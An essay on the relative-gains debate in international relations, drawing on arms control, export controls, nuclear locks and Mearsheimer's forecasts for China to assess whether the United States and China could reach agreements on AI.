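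Both states hold out even though k is zero for each, so their refusals are not a sign of fear. Fearon calls it dubious to link such disputes over distribution to relative gains, as some writers do. The remedy depends on whether a state is bargaining or afraid. A deadline or a side payment may be enough if A is only holding out for better terms, but if A is afraid, it also needs some assurance about what B will do with its gain.

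Fearon also suggests that his theory may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than earlier theories of cooperation did. If he is right, Mearsheimer's nuclear example is weaker, because some of the superpowers' apparent concern about relative gains may have been hard bargaining by governments that each expected to live with the result for a long time.

Fearon also distinguishes negotiations over new benefits from attempts to renegotiate an existing bargain. New benefits can appear when technology changes, as when satellites made it possible to monitor arms treaties that would once have been unworkable. Renegotiation starts when circumstances change and one side threatens to stop cooperating unless it gets better terms. An agreement on AI could involve both. Better ways of checking what a data centre is doing might make a treaty possible, and a change in which country is ahead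 might prompt one of them to demand new terms a few years later.

The threat in the 1998 model is to withhold cooperation. Fearon added force in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), where two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms can deter an attack or seize territory, and they may also help a state get its way in other disputes. Even at peace, both states pay for weapons they would not need if they could commit to keeping their promises. Very low levels of arms are hard to sustain because a state that secretly rearmed might win quickly. A state therefore watches its rival's gains because the rival may spend them on arms, which would improve its bargaining position even if neither side ever fights.

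### Cooperation as a form of self-help

Charles Glaser went further in *Realists as Optimists* (1994), which appeared in the same issue of *International Security* as Mearsheimer's essay. He argued that the realists' own premises can favour cooperation. Fearon summarises his argument as the claim that structural realism, rightly understood, predicts cooperation under some circumstances.

Glaser accepts that states must look after themselves, but he denies that this always means competing. A state may lose an arms race, and even if it keeps up, it may convince a peaceful neighbour that it must prepare for war. Realists are cautious because states cannot be sure of each other's intentions, but the same uncertainty makes it risky to treat another state as hostile.

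He also argues that states need the ability to defend themselves, which is different from having more power than others. Suppose A and B both give up weapons suited to a surprise attack, and this adds 4 to A's security and 7 to B's. In Grieco's formula, B's larger gain counts against the deal. But if B was likely to strike first out of fear, A benefits from B feeling safer, and the deal may be worth more than 4 to A. If B is expansionist, however, it might use its new security to threaten others.

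Mearsheimer would reply that A can never be certain which kind of state B is, and that states have to prepare for the worse case. This argument is strong when a mistake could be fatal, but less persuasive when A gives up little by agreeing or could recover from being wrong. The post on bargaining is more sympathetic to Glaser. It credits him with looking for a realist path to cooperation and grants that self-help could lead there, but criticizes him for staying abstract and not explaining how. Glaser's reasoning shows that a cautious state might want an agreement, but the hard work of designing one it could trust remains.

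### A checklist for AI agreements

These arguments suggest three questions to ask about any proposed agreement on AI. The answers in the middle column weaken the relative-gains objection, and those in the right column strengthen it.

| Question | Objection weaker | Objection stronger |
|---|---|---|
| How many states matter? | Several, and outsiders gain less than the parties | Two, or outsiders gain as much for free |
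| How cheaply do the gains turn into usable force? | They have few military uses, and force costs more than it wins | They improve weapons or cyberattacks that are cheap to use |
| How fast do they turn into force? | Over years, so the other side can respond | Within weeks or months, before the other side can respond |

An agreement between Washington and Beijing is close to the two-state case, because each is the state the other fears most. The presence of several mid-level AI powers would change little if each government still gave nine-tenths of its attention to the other. Snidal's argument therefore gives less reason to expect cooperation between these two countries than among a group of European states sharing the same research.

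A gain is dangerous only if a state can convert it into force and use that force without losing more than it wins. The benefits of a hotline for AI accidents can't be converted into force, but those of a method that makes AI systems more capable in general might be. Nuclear weapons make a major war devastating even for the stronger state, though an AI lead large enough to threaten a rival's nuclear weapons could change that. Cyber operations are a more immediate worry. If B loses only 1 by breaking into a rival's networks and goes unpunished, an advantage that wins it 2 is already worth using, even though it would be far too small to justify an invasion.

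The third question matters because the remedies in the earlier examples can fail when power shifts quickly. A needs time to notice B's spending and match it. Buying B off also becomes harder, since bargaining may break down, at a cost to both sides, when relative power changes by a large amount in a short time (Powell 2004). In the example with a prize of 100, suppose that B's chance of winning a war is about to jump from 50 to 90 per cent. War still costs B 8, so B will soon be able to insist on 82, leaving A with 18. If A fights now, at even odds, it can expect 50 less the cost of the war, so it prefers to fight if the war would cost it less than 32. B would gladly promise to take less than 82 later, but no court could enforce the promise. If B's chance rose by one point a year instead, A could fight next year on almost the same terms, so it would have little reason to fight this year.

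A government that refuses a safety agreement can still face this danger, because its rival's AI systems may improve quickly anyway. An agreement that slowed both sides might remove it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that cooperation can reduce both the dangers of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) and the chance that a rival gains a decisive advantage. If so, even a state with a high k could have reason to accept a limit, provided it could check that its rival was keeping to it.

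## Have rival states really refused deals that benefited both?

Realists have good evidence that governments care how their gains compare with other states', but most of it comes from trade and technology disputes among allies. Clear cases of military rivals turning down a deal that would have helped both are harder to find.

### The cases realists cite

Mearsheimer cites three studies of economic relations among the industrial democracies during the Cold War. He thinks relative gains should hardly have mattered there, because the United States had little to fear militarily from Western Europe or Japan and benefited strategically when their economies grew.

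Grieco studied the Tokyo Round, a set of trade negotiations that ended in 1979 with several agreements, or codes, on barriers other than tariffs. In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990) he compared how well the United States and the European Community put the codes into practice. According to Mearsheimer, Grieco found that the codes' success depended mainly on how the parties expected the gains to be divided. If cheating were the main obstacle to cooperation, the codes should have worked worst where the parties most feared it. The code on government purchasing illustrates how concern about the division of gains can shrink an agreement. The Community signed it but left out the public bodies that bought telecommunications, power and transport equipment, markets that American firms wanted to enter.

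Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) found that in international communications, governments worried little about cheating and a great deal about who would gain more. In his terms, they disagreed over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of deals that cannot be improved for one side without making the other worse off. The outcome usually depended on power. A country with strong transmitters can broadcast across a border without its neighbour's consent, and a country with satellites can photograph others from space, so no common rules emerged for broadcasting or for observation from orbit. Governments did make rules for radio frequencies, because interference hurts everyone who uses a channel and even strong states needed an agreement. They also made rules for telecommunications, and they changed both sets of rules as the balance of power shifted.

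Krasner's account does not depend on the weaker states fearing an attack. It fits Fearon's view of governments bargaining over terms at least as well as it fits Grieco's view of states guarding their safety. Krasner's cases also included a dispute between rivals over broadcasting, in which the Soviet bloc wanted to keep foreign programmes out and the United States opposed it.

Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) covers American policy towards Japan on the FSX fighter, satellites and high-definition television. Mearsheimer reports that concern about relative gains, not cheating, was an important influence on policy in all three. Japan wanted to build its own fighter, but the two governments agreed in 1988 to develop one together from the American F-16. Critics in Congress objected that Japanese firms would use what they learned to compete with American aircraft makers.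 The Bush administration kept the project but got firmer assurances about the American share of the work and limited Japan's access to some of the software. *Troubled Partnership* (Lorell, 1995), a history prepared for the US Air Force, traces the difficult collaboration that followed. The fighter entered Japanese service in 2000.

Neither of the other two disputes ended in a refused agreement. The United States pressed Japan to let foreign firms compete for government satellite contracts, and Japan agreed in 1990. In the television dispute, some American officials and companies wanted public money to keep Japan from dominating the new industry, but the administration turned them down.

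The three studies show that governments watch their partners' gains even when the partners are allies. A realist can argue that military rivals must then care even more about each other's gains. That would follow if the concern came from fear of attack, but even Mearsheimer doubts that it does. If it came from commercial competition or industry lobbying, there is no reason for it to grow with the military threat. In the 1990s Japan seems to have guarded its relative position more closely with the United States, its main military ally, than with China, to which it was the largest aid donor.

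The consequences of failing to agree also differ. If an American–European trade code collapsed, both economies would carry on much as before. Two nuclear powers that fail to agree on how to prevent an accident may suffer far more harm, so they, unlike trading partners, have this reason to accept unequal terms.

### Rivals that refused, and rivals that traded

Export controls are the clearest examples of military rivals refusing deals that would benefit both. For more than four decades, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to restrict sales of militarily useful goods to the Soviet bloc. Many of the sales it blocked, such as those of computers, would have benefited both the American seller and the Soviet buyer. Yet in 1972 the United States sold the Soviet Union huge quantities of grain, which feeds soldiers as well as civilians but does not make missiles more accurate.

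In 1946 the Soviet Union refused an American offer to put atomic energy under an international authority. Under this offer, the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the authority was in place, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. A realist can argue that Moscow refused because the Americans would have kept the weapon, and later the knowledge of how to build it, while Soviet scientists stopped work. That is probably part of the explanation, but each government also doubted that the other would carry out its half of the bargain. Stalin, who was already building a bomb, may also have thought the plan worse than no agreement, so this is not a clear example of a state refusing a deal that would have benefited it.

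Trade between enemies is harder for realists to explain. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers until they went to war in 1914. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil until the summer of 1941, although Japan had been fighting in China for four years. Liberman thinks the gap in gains from trade is likely to be small between the countries that threaten each other most, so a government may tolerate the trade only because little is at stake. The oil sales are hard to explain this way, because Japan's navy could not have fought without the oil.

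Some countries have kept trading with each other after going to war. On the realist argument, at least one side should stop trading so that its enemy cannot turn the proceeds into weapons. *Sleeping with the Enemy* studies seven pairs of states since 1870, using an interrupted time-series model, which compares trade before and after an event. It finds that in most cases war had no significant effect on the pair's trade. This shows that war did not reliably end trade, but not that governments ignored the danger, because seven pairs is a small number and a war can disrupt trade without leaving a clear statistical mark.

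*Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade* explains much of the trade between enemy states by how long the gains from each product take to become military power. A government bans goods that its enemy could use in the current war and may allow the rest. The longer it expects the war to last, the more products it bans, because the enemy has more time to benefit from them. It also cuts off more trade as the war comes closer to threatening its survival.

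The book *Trade in War* adds what the government itself would lose. The table gives its predictions for a single product.

| | The enemy could use its gains soon | The enemy would need a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the trade would cost the state a lot | Trade continues | Trade continues |
| Stopping the trade would cost the state little | Trade stops | Trade continues |

Only one of the four combinations ends in a refusal. The surprising one is the top left corner, where a government lets its enemy buy something useful on the battlefield because losing the revenue would damage its own long-term security. Security still decides every case, as realists expect, but this case contradicts the simple rule that a state will turn down any deal that helps its rival more than itself.

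### What the superpowers agreed to limit

Arms control is a better test than trade, because any gap in gains is already military. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two missile defense sites, later cut to one. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

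The ABM Treaty is evidence against the view that the country ahead in a technology will never accept a limit on it. American missile-defence technology was generally more advanced than the Soviet Union's, so Washington gave up a race that it might have won. But without a treaty, its lead would have been worth less than it looked. A defence good enough to worry Moscow would have led the Soviet Union to build more missiles, and Congress was reluctant to pay for the system anyway. In 1969 the Senate split evenly over funding it, and the vice-president had to break the tie.

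The interim agreement openly raised the question of relative gains. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. The Nixon administration defended the difference by pointing to American advantages that the agreement did not limit, including bombers and missiles with several warheads. Senator Henry Jackson was not satisfied, and Congress approved the agreement but demanded that a future treaty not hold the United States to lower limits than the Soviet Union. The next treaty, SALT II, signed in 1979, set equal ceilings. The Senate never voted on it, because President Carter asked for a delay after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, but both countries broadly observed its limits for several years.

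Jackson's demand was an example of concern for relative gains, and it changed the terms of the next agreement. Whether the terms were balanced depended on the measure, since the Soviet Union led in launchers and the United States in warheads.

But the talks left out the technology that mattered most. In 1970 the United States was about to deploy missiles carrying several warheads that could each strike a different target, known as MIRVs. It offered to ban them if inspectors could visit Soviet sites, a condition Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed banning their production and deployment but not their testing, so that it could catch up. Neither government accepted the other's offer, and both deployed the missiles. Within a few years Soviet MIRVs were the main threat to American land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side, said in 1974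 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

This is the best evidence I know of in the superpowers' record for the realist objection. Each side wanted terms that would protect its own lead or remove the other's, and they missed an agreement that would probably have left both safer. Fear of cheating also played a part. The American demand for inspectors was more than a pretext, because satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile.

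### The locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming unless someone enters the right code. American laboratories developed the locks around 1960, when members of Congress visiting bases in Europe were alarmed to find American weapons lightly guarded and within easy reach of allied forces. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for the American weapons assigned to NATO.

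The United States also wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could kill Americans and might start a war that neither government wanted. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan, which let Soviet officials learn of the idea without any treaty or formal transfer. Scientists from the two countries were also meeting at the Pugwash conferences, a series of unofficial talks on nuclear weapons, so some people on both sides understood the subject and knew each other.

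Washington let Soviet specialists learn that a weapon might carry a lock that only a central authority could open, but not how the American locks worked or were wired into the weapon. Anyone who knew those details might be able to defeat the lock on a stolen American bomb, and the details could also reveal something about the weapon's design. Even a pure safety device may have some military value, because a country that trusts its locks can spread its weapons more widely and keep them at higher readiness.

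Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that such transfers depend much on the technology. A government can pass on the idea behind a simple safety device without revealing much else, but a complicated one requires long contact between specialists, who have to trust each other and may give away secrets as they work. This explains why a rivalry as dangerous as the Cold War did not prevent the sharing of PALs, and why the United States shared only limited information.

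Grieco's verbal rule implies that the United States should have kept quiet about the locks, because the Soviet Union stood to gain more. The Soviets would get safer weapons and firmer control over their own officers, while the Americans would get only a lower risk of being hit by mistake. But a lock does not make a warhead more powerful, and the United States would have been in greater danger without the disclosure. A realist who ties concern about relative gains to usable force can easily accept the case. It is less certain how much the disclosure mattered. The Soviet Union did fit locks to its weapons, but its leaders cared so much about central control that they might have done so anyway.

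Washington treated China differently. When Chinese specialists showed interest in PAL technology in the 1990s, the Clinton administration decided not to share it. The basic idea had been public for thirty years by then, so the only part left to share was one that Washington had also withheld from Moscow.

The refusal came during a period of wide cooperation. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the two countries began working together on nuclear science after the political opening of the early 1970s, and later on nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and security. The United States led in all these fields and China was a latecomer, so China had more to learn. American scientists were still eager to resume a collaboration interrupted by the Communist revolution in 1949. The two countries' weapons laboratories began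 exchanges on securing nuclear material in the mid-1990s. These ended a few years later, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs.

Cooperation later resumed on a narrower subject. In 2016 the two governments opened a centre near Beijing for training in nuclear security, the protection of nuclear material from thieves and terrorists. According to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, competition between the countries has since derailed official engagement even on this. Experts from both sides still meet unofficially, and did so at the centre in July 2026. Nuclear security is still as useful to both countries as it was, and no easier to turn into a weapon. The breakdown in official cooperation therefore suggests that rivalry can stop harmless cooperation as well as the dangerous kind.

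RAND, an American research organisation, uses the PAL story as a precedent for AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) advises building contacts between specialists early, since the nuclear case suggests that later cooperation may depend on them. It also warns that help with safety might advance China's AI capabilities, and suggests that talks on managing risks or reporting incidents may be safer than technical work.

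### What people do in experiments

Experimenters can change one feature of a rivalry while holding the rest constant, which historians can rarely do. Rousseau's *Motivations for Choice* (2002) combined a survey with a repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment. It found that the importance people attached to relative gains varied with their own beliefs, the opponent and the situation, whereas realists and institutionalists each assume that one motive dominates. Many participants also followed some other simple strategy altogether.

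That result favours the conditional theories of Powell and Snidal over any fixed value of Grieco's k. The effect of the opponent also fits the idea that k is partly a forecast of what the other side will do. But the players could not invade one another, so fear for survival was not what made them care about the gap. Their own beliefs also mattered, which is hard for structural realists to explain because they expect states in the same position to behave alike whoever governs them.

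*Fair is Fair* (2015) finds similar variety in how people bargain. It combines a laboratory experiment with archival research on British, French and German diplomacy between the world wars, and builds on evidence that some people care more than others about fairness and reciprocity. A negotiator who rejects a lopsided offer may do so only because it seems unfair. To an observer, this looks the same as a refusal based on fear. But an apology or a symbolic concession might satisfy someone who feels cheated, though it would not reassure someone who expects an attack.

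Public opinion about China gives more direct evidence. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* reports a survey experiment from the US–China trade war. When a trade deal benefited both countries, respondents wanted their own country to gain more than its partner. When the partner lost, this preference no longer made the deal more attractive on balance.

Grieco's formula does not predict that. Suppose a deal gives one's own country 4. It is worth 4 + 2k if the partner gains 2, and 4 + 8k if the partner loses 4. The formula therefore implies that people should like the second deal much better, especially if they care a lot about relative gains. The findings suggest that something else offsets this preference. People may want to come out ahead of a rival but dislike harming it.

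These are opinions about trade, and ordinary citizens have little at stake in their answers. A president deciding whether to share AI research would have to consider intelligence reports, military advisers and political opponents. The experiments are more useful as evidence against the claim that people always care about relative gains than as a guide to what a government would do.

### Refusal, bargaining or selective cooperation?

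Rival states have usually cooperated selectively, withholding what the other side could soon use against them and sharing or trading what it could not. The United States sold the Soviet Union grain but not advanced computers, and disclosed the idea of a permissive action link (a lock against unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon) but not the design. Allies usually bargain hard, and the superpowers often did too. Outright refusal is rarer and mostly involves technologies with direct military uses. This record counts against the strict version of the relative-gains claim, but it offers supporters of AI agreements only modest encouragement, because advanced AI may be something the other side could soon use against them.

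However, the record probably understates how often states have refused such deals. Diplomats seldom propose a deal that they expect their own generals or the other government to reject, so fear will have prevented some agreements before anyone proposed them. Archives may preserve an official's argument against making an offer, but probably not ideas that nobody thought worth writing down.

The same difficulty affects the evidence for institutions. Mearsheimer argues that to support institutionalism, its defenders need to find agreements that fear of cheating would have prevented without the institutions, not just examples of cooperation. By the same standard, realists need to find failed deals that both sides would have signed if they had not cared about the gap in gains. Few cases on either side meet that standard. Even a recorded proposal can mislead, as when both superpowers proposed on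 paper to ban MIRVs.

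## Must a rising China seek to dominate its region?

Mearsheimer argues that a rising China must seek to dominate its region, and he would say the same of any country that grew as strong. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Inevitable Rivalry* (2021), he writes that China is imitating the United States, which came to dominate the Western Hemisphere, and that a democratic China would have the same motive.

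A friendlier leader in Beijing would therefore not refute Mearsheimer. Testing his claim means asking whether the pressures he describes would push a sensible government to try to dominate its region. Whether China's words and conduct suggest that it has this aim is a separate question.

### From five assumptions to regional hegemony

Mearsheimer listed five assumptions in 1994 and kept them, slightly reworded, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*:

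1. States live in anarchy.
2. Great powers have some ability to attack and hurt each other.
3. No state can be certain that another will not use this ability against it.
4. States put survival first, which means keeping their territory and control of their own political order.
5. States are rational. They think about how to survive and consider how others will respond to what they do.

Mearsheimer accepts that a rational state can make mistakes, because its rivals have reason to hide their weaknesses and aims. No single one of his five assumptions would make a state aggressive, but he thinks that together they do. Since any great power could attack and none can be trusted completely, each has reason to fear the others. In anarchy, a state must provide for its own safety and treat its allies as temporary. Its protection is to be stronger than potential attackers, and it has to decide how much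 stronger is enough. Waltz thinks it should stop once it has a secure place in the balance of power. Mearsheimer replies that no state can know how strong its rivals will be in ten or twenty years. He concludes that "the best way to ensure their survival is to be the most powerful state" (quoted in Slenzok 2025, *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*).

Mearsheimer thinks no state can rule the world, because it is too hard to land an army on a rival great power's territory from across the sea and keep it there. He calls this the stopping power of water. In 2001 he allowed one exception, for a state that could destroy its rivals' nuclear forces and so escape retaliation. Otherwise the best position a great power can reach is to dominate its own region while preventing any other state from dominating another region.

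Regional hegemony has real advantages. Even Foreign Policy's *Stop Worrying About Chinese Hegemony in Asia* grants that a regional hegemon has little reason to fear attack at home, is less vulnerable to blockade and can expect deference from its neighbours. It can also send forces to other parts of the world more easily, which is one reason Mearsheimer expects an existing hegemon to oppose a new one overseas.

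### Wanting hegemony and bidding for it

A state would be safer as a regional hegemon, but that does not mean it should try to become one, because the attempt may fail. Jonathan Kirshner, a classical realist, raised this objection in *The Tragedy of Offensive Realism* (2012). Classical realism is an older tradition that explains foreign policy by leaders' judgement and ambitions as well as by power. Slenzok takes up the objection and finds that four of the five bids for regional hegemony that Mearsheimer discusses, all four in Europe or Asia, ended in disaster for the state that made them. The fifth was by the United States, whose neighbours were unusually weak.

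Whether a bid for hegemony makes a great power safer depends partly on how safe it already is and how likely the bid is to succeed. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a great power has a 95 per cent chance of surviving the next fifty years if it keeps its present position, 99 per cent if it becomes a hegemon, and 50 per cent if it bids and fails. A bid then makes it safer only if the chance of success is above about 92 per cent. If its present position gave it only a 70 per cent chance of survival, a bid with a 41 per cent chance of success would make it safer.

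So the conclusion depends on how unsafe an ordinary great power is, which the five assumptions do not specify. Slenzok thinks the United States, Russia and China are all exceptionally secure, with very little to fear from invasion. If he is right, China is much closer to the first case than the second.

Mearsheimer answers that defensive realists exaggerate the obstacles to expansion. In *The Tragedy* he cites a count of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, of which the side that started the war won 39, or about 60 per cent. But most of those wars were far smaller than an attempt to master a continent, and odds of 60 per cent would not be good enough for such an attempt anyway. His argument that a rational state waits until the odds are good is stronger. But it implies that China would seek dominance only when it was likely to succeed, and until then might behave much like a cautious power that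 never meant to try.

Mearsheimer's own view of Asia suggests that China has poor odds of dominating the region. He expects most of China's neighbours to join the United States in containing it, and a rational government in Beijing can foresee this too. He could reply that such coalitions form slowly, because each member hopes the others will do the work.

That reply has some historical support. Lind (2018), in *John Mearsheimer on International Relations, Great Power Politics*, points out that Britain and France did not go to war to stop the United States from expanding across North America, and that America's allies did not combine against it after the Cold War. He adds that outside Europe, groups of competing states have usually ended up under one empire, as the Warring States of ancient China did. So states do not always resist a rising neighbour, but China's neighbours today include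 Japan and India, and the United States has promised to defend several others.

### The forecast for China and the United States

In 2001 the United States was welcoming China into the World Trade Organization, hoping that trade would make China freer and more cooperative. Mearsheimer wrote that year that this policy would fail. According to UnHerd, he argued that China would turn its new wealth into military power and use it to dominate northeast Asia.

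John Mearsheimer rewrote the final chapter of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* for the 2014 edition as "Can China Rise Peacefully?", and his answer was no. He expected Beijing to try to push American forces out of Asia, much as the United States had told the European powers to stay out of the Americas. He also expected Washington to go to great lengths to prevent this, with help from China's neighbours, including India, Japan, South Korea, Vietnam and Russia.

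Much of this looks prescient. Trump abandoned engagement in 2017 and Biden did not restore it, as one would expect if the rivalry does not depend on who is president. But Russia has sided with China, and the United States pursued engagement for a quarter of a century after the Cold War, neither of which fits as well.

Mearsheimer bases his forecast of American behaviour partly on the past. The United States helped to defeat Imperial Germany, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan and then contained the Soviet Union, each of which might have dominated Europe or Asia. The danger to the United States from a hegemon 6,000 miles away is less obvious. Mearsheimer argues that such a state might interfere in the Western Hemisphere and would make it harder for Washington to project power elsewhere. Other scholars doubt this, and he and Joshua Byun are writing a book to persuade them. They make their case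 in a talk whose transcript The Singju Post (2026) has published.

China's size also matters to the forecast. In the mid-1970s, at the height of its power, the Soviet Union had less than 1.2 times as many people as the United States and was almost 60 per cent as wealthy. By 2021, on Mearsheimer's figures, China had four times as many people as the United States and about 70 per cent of its wealth. If Chinese income per head reached half the American level by 2050, China's economy would be 1.8 times the size of America's.

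Mearsheimer has since become more cautious. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), he looks ahead fifty years, and according to India's World he does not expect China to overtake the United States by 2076. China's population is ageing and shrinking, while the United States can add to its own through immigration. He still regards China as a potential regional hegemon in East Asia and thinks at least one major US–China crisis is likely in those fifty years.

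The revision could make China either more or less dangerous. If China never becomes much stronger than the United States, it has less chance of driving the United States out of Asia, so a rational government has less reason to try. But leaders who think their country's relative power is about to peak might prefer to act before it does.

American policy before 2017 is hard for offensive realism to explain. Four successive presidents helped a potential rival grow rich, and Mearsheimer knows of no comparable case. He thinks Washington should have imposed harsher trade terms on China in the 1990s, even at some cost to itself, because the much smaller Chinese economy would have suffered more. This applies the relative-gains argument to trade policy. But if great powers are rational and have little choice about competing, as the theory holds, the United States would have imposed such terms.

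He explains the lapse by the absence of any rival great power after 1991, which left Washington free to act on its liberal beliefs. This is plausible, and he can add that China has never had the same freedom, because it has always faced a stronger United States. But his explanation implies that beliefs can guide a great power's conduct for decades when it feels safe. Predicting China's conduct would then require knowing whether its leaders feel that safe, and the theory was supposed to work without knowing what leaders think.

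Others dispute his history. RAND's *Shaping China's Ambitions* (2022) argues that the United States never had the option of stifling China's rise, and that China's ambitions need not be militarily aggressive. It warns that claims to the contrary could become articles of faith, as similar claims did early in the Cold War, and make the rivalry more dangerous.

### What the theory implies for AI

Mearsheimer has said little about AI. When Liu, Zhao and Yang (2024) interviewed him for the Chinese Communist Party newspaper *Global Times* (*John Mearsheimer says he hopes future China-US ties could prove him wrong*), they asked whether AI could end the tragedy of great-power politics. He said that AI might greatly change how states compete, as nuclear weapons did, but that they would go on competing because they would still lack a "night watchman" to protect them. He did not discuss safety agreements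 or limits on AI training, so claims about what his theory implies for them are other people's inferences.

Offensive realism implies that two countries that each want to be the strongest will treat AI as a source of wealth and military power and try to lead in it. Mearsheimer counts leadership in advanced technologies among China's goals. He also regrets that Washington did not strictly control technology exports in the 1990s, when Chinese companies were mainly copying and controls would have hurt them most. An offensive realist would therefore expect the United States to keep its best AI chips from China, and China to build its own. Neither would sign a treaty that kept it in second place or be much reassured by the other's promises of peaceful use.

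American policy has only partly fitted offensive realism. The Biden administration began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, but in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. A government that put relative power first would have allowed this only if it thought the chips would do China little good, or that selling them would keep China dependent on American suppliers. Some officials did make the second argument.

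The theory's implications are less clear for AI that endangers everyone. Mearsheimer's states fear each other, but a state that puts survival first should also fear a system that nobody can control, including one built by its rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, much as Mearsheimer does, that states are rational and put survival first, and concludes that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would be self-defeating. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also start from the fear for survival but expect states to sabotage a rival's project, according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Which policy best serves a state's survival depends on what the technology can do.

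AI might even undermine the claim that oceans limit a country to dominating its own region, because a country can launch a cyberattack without moving an army across the Pacific. If AI let one country disable another's nuclear forces, that country would fall under the exception Mearsheimer allowed in 2001 and could hope to dominate more than its own region.

### Must states assume the worst?

Several critics have noticed that Mearsheimer's five assumptions are no stronger than Waltz's, yet the two give states opposite advice. One of them, Shiping Tang, traces the difference to Mearsheimer's remark that states "must make worst-case assumptions about their rivals' intentions". He calls this a sixth assumption, and the other five do not imply it. A state can be uncertain about its rivals' intentions without assuming the worst, just as a driver can be unsure that oncoming cars will stay in their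 lane without steering as though every one will hit her.

Slenzok argues that people deal with this kind of uncertainty all the time. Entrepreneurs cannot be sure what their customers will want, but they invest anyway, and many turn out to be right. Governments likewise judge each other from past dealings, current behaviour and intelligence. He also finds a contradiction in the theory, which expects rational states to consider each other's preferences. They can do this only if they can learn something about those preferences, and in that case a peaceful state has some way of showing that it is peaceful.

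Slenzok's example is Canada, which knows, though not for certain, that the United States will not overrun it any time soon. In 2025, however, President Trump repeatedly said that Canada should become the fifty-first American state. Few Canadians expected an invasion, but many became less sure of a neighbour they had trusted for generations. This illustrates Mearsheimer's point that intentions can change quickly.

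Uncertainty about other states' intentions matters most over long periods. Chinese officials may be able to judge what Washington wants this year, but a navy or an AI industry takes decades to build, and nobody knows who will govern either country in 2045. That is a good reason for China to maintain armed forces, allies and its own technology industry as insurance, but a weaker reason to seek dominance, which frightens other states and so creates some of the danger it is meant to prevent.

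Slenzok also questions whether survival always comes first. A people can outlive its state and may be better off without it, as he thinks North Koreans would be if the South annexed their country. Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato reply that a state's purpose, unlike a firm's, is simply to exist, and that nationalism makes its people unwilling to give it up. Few would doubt that such nationalism is strong in China, so the objection does little to weaken the argument there. Slenzok's stronger point is that security competes with other goals for resources. The safer a government already is, the more it may prefer to spend additional money on growth or on keeping itself in power at home.

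He adds that leaders seldom suffer personally for the wars they start. He means this as a criticism of theories that treat states as single rational actors, but it should not reassure China's neighbours, because a leader who would suffer little from a war may gamble more readily than a state that cared only about surviving. Rosecrance's *War and Peace* (2002) also criticises Mearsheimer for treating every decision about national security as rational. In 1941 Japan attacked a country that could mobilise far greater forces, expecting Washington to compromise after a few early defeats.

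If such choices matter, so do other countries' responses to them. *Addressing the China Challenge*, a review in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, rejects the view that China must become aggressive whatever anyone does, because the choices of great powers help to shape world politics. On that view, it notes, there would be no point in trying to influence China, and Washington might as well make its adversary as miserable as possible. Kirshner also feared that if Washington acted on Mearsheimer's theory, it would help to create the hostile China that the theory predicts. Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, praised the theory as a major advance but thought its pessimism was not fully justified, partly because it neglects domestic politics and institutions.

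### Nuclear weapons and the Pacific

Charles Glaser argued in 1994 that states can look after themselves by cooperating, and he applied the idea to China in *Will China's Rise Lead to War?* (2011). He argued that China does not need to dominate Asia to survive, because China and the United States can each protect their homeland without making the other less safe. The Pacific makes a Chinese invasion of the United States practically impossible, and nuclear weapons let each country threaten terrible retaliation even if the other becomes much richer.

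This reassurance is weaker for the places between the two homelands. The United States has promised to defend Japan and South Korea, and China depends on sea routes that the US Navy could cut. Glaser acknowledged these dangers and considered Taiwan the most serious. Beijing regards the island as part of China, so even a cautious Chinese government might fight over it. He suggested that Washington consider backing away from its commitment to Taiwan. Opponents answer that Beijing might then expect further concessions.

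Mearsheimer replies that nuclear weapons have not ended great-power rivalry. He told the *Global Times* that the United States and China compete today just as the United States and Japan did in the 1930s, before such weapons existed. But the United States and Japan went to war, while the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. In 1990 Mearsheimer named nuclear weapons among the causes of the long peace in Europe. Glaser does not deny that China and the United States will compete, but he argues that they need not compete as fiercely as states without the protection of nuclear weapons.

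Mearsheimer's better reply is that leaders might be readier to risk a war over Taiwan than they were to risk one in central Europe during the Cold War. A war in central Europe would probably have killed tens of millions of people, and leaders knew it, whereas a war at sea over Taiwan might look more limited. This is a serious worry, but it would be just as serious if China wanted only Taiwan.

If water stops armies, it helps to protect Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines from China, as it does the United States. Rosecrance doubts that water matters so much, since Japan crossed the sea easily when its opponents were weak. Either way, China could hardly conquer its neighbours while the United States was defending them.

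Mearsheimer's argument does not require China to conquer anyone, since the United States dominates the Western Hemisphere without ruling Canada or Mexico. A dominant China might be satisfied with an Asia that had no American bases and no neighbour willing to defy it on important matters. This aim is more plausible than conquest, but harder to distinguish from a large country's ordinary wish to get its way.

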